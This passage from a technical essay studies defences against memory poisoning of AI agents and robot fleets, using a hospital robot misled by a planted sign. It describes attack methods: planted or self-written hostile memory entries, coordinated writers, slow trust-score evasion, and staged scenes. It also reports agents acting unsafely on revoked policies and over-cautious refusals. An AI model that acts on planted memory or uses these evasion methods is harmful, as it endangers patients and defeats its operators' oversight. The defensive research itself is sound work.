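$$\binom{19}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5}=0.75.$$

The attacker needs the hostile entry to appear in at least three of the five draws, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.25^{\,i}\,0.75^{\,5-i}\approx 0.104.$$

The measured rates were lower. When an attacker used ordinary questions to make the agent itself write the hostile entry, the full defence reduced the attack success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% over 150 trials. With one hostile entry planted in advance, the rate was 8.0%. As in Ouyang and Hou's tests, signatures alone stopped only the unsigned entries.

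The protection depends on hostile entries being rare. When three of only 13 entries were hostile, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. The method also needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

A robot faces two further problems. Sharma wrote down the correct and malicious answers for every test scenario, but a hospital's judging model would have no such list. The same arithmetic also applies to a lone true entry. If 19 old entries describe a working lift and one new entry reports a fault, the new entry has only a 10.4% chance of appearing in most of the draws. Voting over samples can therefore make a robot slower to detect changes in the world.

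### Patterns and track records

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) looks for signs that one attacker wrote several of the retrieved entries. Its detector ignores the text and measures the fraction of pairs of entries that came close together in time, how much the writers repeat, and the fraction of entries that share a session. In the paper's example, one writer stores three false statements within four seconds, and a fourth entry comes from an encyclopedia. Three of the six pairs are close in time, which gives 0.5. The four entries have two writers, which gives $1-2/4=0.5$, and three of the entries share a session, which gives 0.75. The combined score is above the threshold, so the detector flags the group.

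Across 48 test settings, a language model that judged entries one at a time caught 38% of the coordinated attacks on average. Adding the pattern detector raised this to 99%, with false alarms on 9.6% of clean groups. Detection fell to 47% when attackers disguised all three patterns. Deshmukh and colleagues do not cover attacks that use a single entry.

An honest robot looks worse than the attacker in the example. If Robot 1 stores four captions in twelve seconds on one trip along a corridor, the three measures are 1, 0.75 and 1. A fleet would have to retrain the detector on its own records and compare who made each claim instead of which robot stored it.

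*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each writer a trust score. Verified and consistent entries raise the score, contradictions lower it, and the software blocks a writer whose score falls below 0.3. In simulations of 200 operations per writer, honest writers ended at about 0.95 and a hostile one at 0.05. The score of a writer that behaved well for 100 operations and then turned hostile fell from 0.90 to 0.25.

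That fall may come too late. Under the update rule that Bhardwaj describes, a contradictory entry changes a writer's score $t$ to

$$t-\frac{0.02}{1+0.01\,n},$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier signals about that writer. A writer with a score of 1 and 100 earlier signals would have to contradict itself or others 84 times in a row before the software blocked it. (The simulations used a different formula, so their timing may differ.) A thief with the facilities officer's password needs only one order. A track record is more useful against honest sources that are often mistaken, such as a door sensor that keeps reporting the wrong state. The score should then belong to the sensor or the person. If it belonged to the robot that stored the claim, Robot 1 would lose trust for accurately copying bad signs.

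### A fresh look

The simplest way to find out whether the world has changed is to look again. Robot 4 can look through the doorway before it enters the yard, even if the order is recent. A second look with the same kind of sensor is weaker evidence than a look with a different kind, as Li found when the CoreSense gate relied on two camera views.

In a staged scene, an observation from a different robot may not help. If Robot 3 calls the wedged lift, the lift won't come for it either, and the two observations will agree. The records are independent, but the attacker controls what both robots observe. A better check uses something the attacker hasn't arranged, such as the lift controller's log, which would show a door held open on the third floor. No sensor can reveal that an officer chose the wrong door or that a thief used the officer's account. To check for either, somebody has to call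 the office on a number the hospital already has.

### Useful information from strangers

Each of these additions makes it harder for false statements to affect the robot, but most do the same to true statements. When Louck removed the rule that lets trusted sources confirm outside information, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Karunanidhi expects the loss to grow in proportion to the memory's reliance on untrusted sources, so an assistant that gets 10% of its evidence from them would lose about 10% of its answers.

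Spencer's test may understate this drawback. Before the comparison, Spencer tried 220 questions on a model with access to all the messages and dropped five that it failed. The model had declined to assert facts that appeared only in someone else's email, such as a message from a relative. The same caution protects against planted claims, so the test rewarded it but excluded the questions on which it did harm.

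If a hospital visitor warns Robot 4 about broken glass around the corner, and the robot discards the warning because it came from a visitor, it may drive through the glass. The rule that any source may inform a plan avoids this, although the fleet would need to limit how often one unconfirmed claim can trigger a check.

### When a trusted origin is enough

Whether a trusted origin is good enough evidence for a claim depends on what the claim is about, as Khalastchi noted of people's statements. Staff approval exists only because the right people gave it, so an authenticated order from the facilities office is nearly all the evidence of approval there could be. Someone may still have made the wrong selection or used a stolen account, but a call to the office would usually catch either problem. An authenticated report that the lift works is weaker evidence, because the lift can be broken even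 if the right people signed the report.

The last claim in the argument for provenance is therefore mostly right about permissions but wrong about the physical world. A robot about to leave by the dock door needs permission from a trusted source and a recent observation of the conditions outside. If contractors have dug up the yard since Monday, Robot 4 should stay indoors even though the order is still genuine.

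## Revocation and audit: removing a bad source and tracing its effects

Provenance also helps with recovery after an injection succeeds. Suppose the hospital had no rule about doors that Tuesday, so Robot 4 followed the overnight summary and took the medicines out through the loading dock. The medicines are missing, and at 17:00 the facilities office confirms that nobody approved using that door. The hospital now has to clean the fleet's memory and find out what else the sheet affected. Ding and colleagues describe this kind of rollback as the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's memory.

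### Finding the source and its descendants

The search works backwards from Robot 4's route, which came from the overnight line. That line was derived from Robot 1's entry about the sheet and Robot 2's failed attempt to call the lift. The hospital should revoke the sheet rather than Robot 1, because Robot 1 copied the words accurately and stored thousands of reliable entries that day.

There is some evidence that removing entries by source works better than looking for suspicious text. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for memory operations and compares seven ways to clean a store containing 30 planted entries. The score is

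$$\frac{2\,ER\cdot UR}{ER+UR}\times RR,$$

where $ER$ measures how much planted content is gone, $UR$ how much useful memory remains, and $RR$ how well the store resists the planted content's return. Doing nothing scores 0, and so does wiping the store. Removing entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036. Munirathinam built both the format and the benchmark, so the size of the gap is uncertain. No automatic method that spared the rest of the store could remove a false instruction embedded in a genuine memory from a trusted source.

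The software then works forwards from the revoked entries. In the notation of Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, the affected set is

$$C(F)=\mathrm{Reach}(F;E^{\text{inf}}),$$

where $F$ is the set of revoked entries and $E^{\text{inf}}$ contains the links from each entry to those it influenced. Here the set includes Robot 1's entry, the overnight line and any route note that Robot 3 based on that line. It also includes Robot 4's own record of having delivered through the yard, which the fleet might otherwise reuse as a successful method.

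Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems on deletions, corrections and interface changes, and between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained available afterwards.

### Withdrawing and rebuilding

MemoRepair withdraws the whole affected set before repairing anything, so no robot can retrieve the old line while the repair is running. It then chooses which entries to rebuild from the surviving sources by solving

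$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i-\lambda c_i)\,x_i,\qquad x_i\le x_j \text{ if rebuilding } i \text{ requires } j.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the software rebuilds entry $i$ and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the entry's value, $c_i$ is the work needed to rebuild it, and $\lambda$ sets how much that work counts. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the overnight summary has a value of 2 but takes 3 units of work to rebuild. Rebuilding it alone gives $2-3=-1$, so it isn't worthwhile. But if a delivery guide with a value of 4 and 2 units of work depends on the summary, rebuilding both gives $(2-3)+(4-2)=1$, so the software rebuilds both.

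MemoRepair left no affected entries in use, but this follows from the assumption that the store has a complete record of influence. Most withdrawn memories stayed withdrawn. After deletions, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on another, and attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures to only 24.6% and 5.5%.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to avoid unnecessary withdrawals by keeping a derived entry if its history also leads to a trusted source outside the fault, even if that source supports only part of the entry. This rule would fail on the overnight line because Robot 2's observation would keep the whole line, including the false approval.

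The rule was also lenient in the main test of 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, where it kept 141 of 143 derived memories and quarantined none. The method corrected 85.3% of the failed answers, but 26.6% of the corrected answers failed again when the agent reused the repaired memory. Rerunning nearly every step reduced this to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. A hospital could rerun a robot's planning this way, but it could not rerun deliveries the robot had already made.

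The safest way to repair the overnight line is to write a new one from Robot 2's entry alone: "Robot 2 called the main lift on Monday evening and it did not come."

Asking the agent to clean its own memory is less dependable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had software agents store harmful content during ordinary tasks, then gave them the same neutral clean-up prompt. A repair counted as successful only if it removed the harmful content and kept every required good memory. Across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, the agents succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Switching from an agent's built-in memory to another system changed the success rate by as much as 41.3 percentage points.

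### Reaching the other robots

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a shared copy as another derived entry, so revoking the original also quarantines the copy. Quarantining copies is easier in a single shared store than in a fleet, where Robot 3 may be offline in a basement when the hospital revokes the sheet.

One solution would be a numbered, signed list of revocations. Each robot would check that it has the latest number before a governed action such as leaving the building, and would keep to the usual doors if it couldn't check. Each revocation should include the original entry's identifier and hash so that a robot can find copies stored under other names.

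The system also needs a rule for who may revoke an entry. Ding and colleagues list rollback as a new attack surface, and anyone who can revoke entries could remove a true warning about a wet floor. A hospital might let any staff member suspend an entry for an hour but require the fleet operator's signature to revoke it.

### Revoked entries that still govern

Marking an entry as revoked achieves nothing if searches still return it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems for software agents act on such marks. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and passed the search results to a model that chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran ten trials for each pairing of nine scenarios with nine models.

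In one set of tests, the old policy was written to the store already marked as revoked, where the system allowed this. In another, the system received plain text announcing the change and had to work out that the old policy no longer applied.

| System | Old policy revoked directly | Change announced in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Search returned it | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
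| Zep | Not possible through its interface | Recorded it in 6 of 9, but hid the status from applications |
| mem0 | Search withheld it by default, but returned it with the filter off | Recorded none |
| langmem | System had deleted it | Recorded none |
| cognee | System had deleted it | Recorded none |

Graphiti and the unfiltered version of mem0 ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest that old policies tend to have firmer wording, which similarity search favours. With these two setups, the models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

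The rate varied widely around that average. It was 81.0% in scenarios where the prompt had no rule against the action and 12.9% where it had one. GPT-5.5 took the unsafe action in 33.3% of its trials, and more capable models were not consistently safer. The group wrote all nine scenarios, so the figures show that the failure can happen but don't measure how often it happens in deployed systems.

Filtering out revoked entries before the model read anything reduced unsafe actions to zero. Instructing the model to ignore superseded facts reduced them only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text didn't show which policy was superseded.

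The filter stopped working once an agent had saved a decision based on the old policy. When an application stored that decision explicitly, later agents acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs at the next step, even with the filter on. When Graphiti selected what to store, it kept few of these decisions, and the unsafe rate was 7.5%. Robot 4's record of its trip through the yard is the same kind of entry, since it is new, correctly signed and not marked as revoked.

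A second agent that searched the same store without a filter was little help as a check, because it repeated the first agent's unsafe choice 96.3% of the time. Filtering every agent's searches prevented this, so each robot in a fleet has to apply the filter itself.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the missing control is a check on whether an entry is still valid when the agent reads it, not provenance. They are right about the policies, because both came from a legitimate source. But if a saved decision listed the old policy as a parent, a forward trace from that policy would find it. Lineage could therefore probably fix the failure that the filter did not prevent, though they did not test this.

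### Linking the delivery to the sheet

To explain Robot 4's trip, an investigator needs an unbroken set of records from the motors back to the sheet. An early model for such records is the ethical black box, a flight recorder for robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for it. The recorder receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it can't affect the robot's behaviour.

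| Question | Record needed | Dedicated field in the 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What did the robot do? | Motor commands and actual positions | Yes, optional |
| What did the planner order? | The function call and its arguments | A decision code and reason, optional |
| What had the planner read? | The identifier and version of every entry in its input | None |
| Where did those entries come from? | Lineage and signatures | None |
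| What did the camera see? | The frame | Yes, optional |

A manufacturer could put memory identifiers in a spare field the draft leaves open. It would also need to log the planner's whole input, because some systems insert memories automatically and a log of searches would miss them. The optional reason for a decision is weaker evidence if a language model writes it, since the model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

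The draft also protects each record with only a non-cryptographic checksum, so the recorder would need signatures or a Merkle log to reveal deliberate edits.

Another problem is that the draft's recorder overwrites its oldest records when it is full. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Robot 1 photographed the sheet at 15:10 on Monday, nearly 26 hours before the facilities office answered, so even a 25-hour recorder would have overwritten the photograph by then. A robot with persistent memory should keep evidence for as long as any active entry depends on it.

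The 2022 draft was issued for comment and places no duty on manufacturers, although Winfield and colleagues hoped that regulators would eventually require such recorders. Cars already have a technical standard for event recorders, which the engineering body IEEE published in 2004 and revised in 2021, but the standard doesn't by itself oblige anyone to fit one.

Logs also leave gaps that only people can fill. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with a wearable robot, and volunteer investigators compared witness accounts with the recorder's data. In the hospital example, the records would identify the sheet as the source, but a witness might know who taped it up.

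### Which past actions depended on it

A forward trace lists every delivery whose planner had the overnight line in its input, even when the robot took its usual route. To narrow the list, the hospital could apply Gao and colleagues' removal test to the saved inputs. The hospital would need to run each input several times with the line and several times without it, because a model's answers can vary.

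If the action is reversible, MemTX logs a duty to compensate for it. Otherwise, it marks the action as an irreversible effect. Li and colleagues tested its rules over 5.5 million possible states and found no violations. The test covered the bookkeeping, not whether anybody recovered the medicines, and MemTX can't repair unrecorded derivations. It also classifies each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, which suits robots poorly because one delivery can include both reversible and irreversible steps.

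### A signed history of changes

An investigator also needs to know what the fleet's memory contained when Robot 4 acted. If the hospital revokes the sheet on Tuesday evening and the database keeps only the current label, Robot 4 will appear to have ignored the revocation, even though it acted earlier.

Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, keeps a signed history of such changes for software agents. Each memory has a weight that affects how often searches return it, and good or bad outcomes move the weight up or down. The software never overwrites the memory's content. For each change of weight from $q_{i-1}$ to $q_i$, it computes

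$$h_i=H\big(P\,\|\,m\,\|\,q_{i-1}\,\|\,q_i\,\|\,\mu_i\,\|\,h_{i-1}\big),$$

where $P$ is a fixed label for this kind of record, $m$ identifies the memory, and $\mu_i$ is the hash of the signed record that authorises the change. Since each value includes the previous one, removing or reordering a change breaks the chain. A separate signature ties the authorisation to the two weights, so an edit made directly in the database fails verification.

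A second chain records judgements about whether a memory is poisoned, which can be "unverified", "suspect", "likely", "confirmed" or "refuted". A later judgement can reverse an earlier one without erasing it. The hospital could mark the sheet as confirmed poison on Tuesday evening, and the chain would still show that the entry was unverified that morning. Each chain covers one memory, so the software would still need lineage to find the summary.

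The overhead is small. In 20 measured changes, the median time was 4.9 milliseconds and each change took up an average of 966 bytes. At that rate, a million changes would take up just under a gigabyte.

Saidi also tested the labels against 500 planted passages aimed at 100 questions. Planted passages appeared in the top five search results for 94 questions without the labels and for none with them. The software wrongly labelled only 4 of 18,808 clean passages. But the detector looked for groups of passages with the same unusual opening, which a single sheet by a lift wouldn't produce. Saidi built and evaluated the system alone. The system also sets a minimum weight for each memory, so bad outcomes can never completely exclude one from searches, and a robot would need a separate rule to withdraw revoked entries.

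### Costs of keeping the evidence

**Storage.** The signed records are small, but the images behind them take up a lot of space. If a robot stores a caption every three seconds for 12 hours, and each caption is based on six frames of 200 kilobytes, the frames total about 17 gigabytes a day. Keeping one frame per caption reduces this to 2.9 gigabytes, and keeping that frame only for the 1% of entries that contain text from the scene reduces it to about 29 megabytes. A fleet could keep the frames for entries with text as long as any entry depends on them, and delete the rest after a few weeks. However, the evidence of a staged scene without text, such as the wedged lift, might then be deleted before anyone suspected the scene was staged.

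**Bystanders' privacy.** A frame of the sheet may also show a patient in a hospital gown. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open how a robot's recorder should protect the privacy of its data. The robot could keep only the part of the frame that shows the sheet, sign it, and encrypt it so that only investigators can open it. Provenance records are also sensitive because they show which nurse said what, where and when. Replacing names with codes, and storing the list that matches codes to names elsewhere, would limit what a leak reveals.

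**Deletion.** People may have a legal right to have their data erased, for example under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but an audit log is useful because nobody can erase it. The Memorywire format hides a deleted entry by default and offers permanent deletion for GDPR requests. The MutMem format can delete only the whole store, so fulfilling one patient's request would mean deleting all of the hospital's memories.

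A log that holds only hashes and deletion markers, like MemLineage's, eases this conflict. But a plain hash of a short sentence can still reveal it, since somebody could hash likely sentences about a patient until one matched. The software should add a secret random value before hashing, then erase that value together with the sentence. Lineage also helps with deletion, because the trace that finds copies of a false claim also finds summaries containing a patient's details. The hospital would still need legal advice on whether it may keep the remaining hashes.

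A robot that receives a memory from another maker's robot may lose the record of where that memory came from. Munirathinam found that two of five memory systems had no separate field for the user. One of them, cognee, didn't return the permanent identifier of a new entry to applications, so they couldn't delete the entry. A revocation notice sent to such a system couldn't be matched to the entries it was meant to remove.

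Memorywire is meant to provide a shared format for exchanging memories, but its source field is optional, and a robot's position and map version would have to go in a free-form field. It would be safer to send the original signed entry unchanged alongside the translated version. The receiving robot could then verify the original, keep its identifier for later revocations, and treat any memory that arrives without a signed original as coming from an unknown source.
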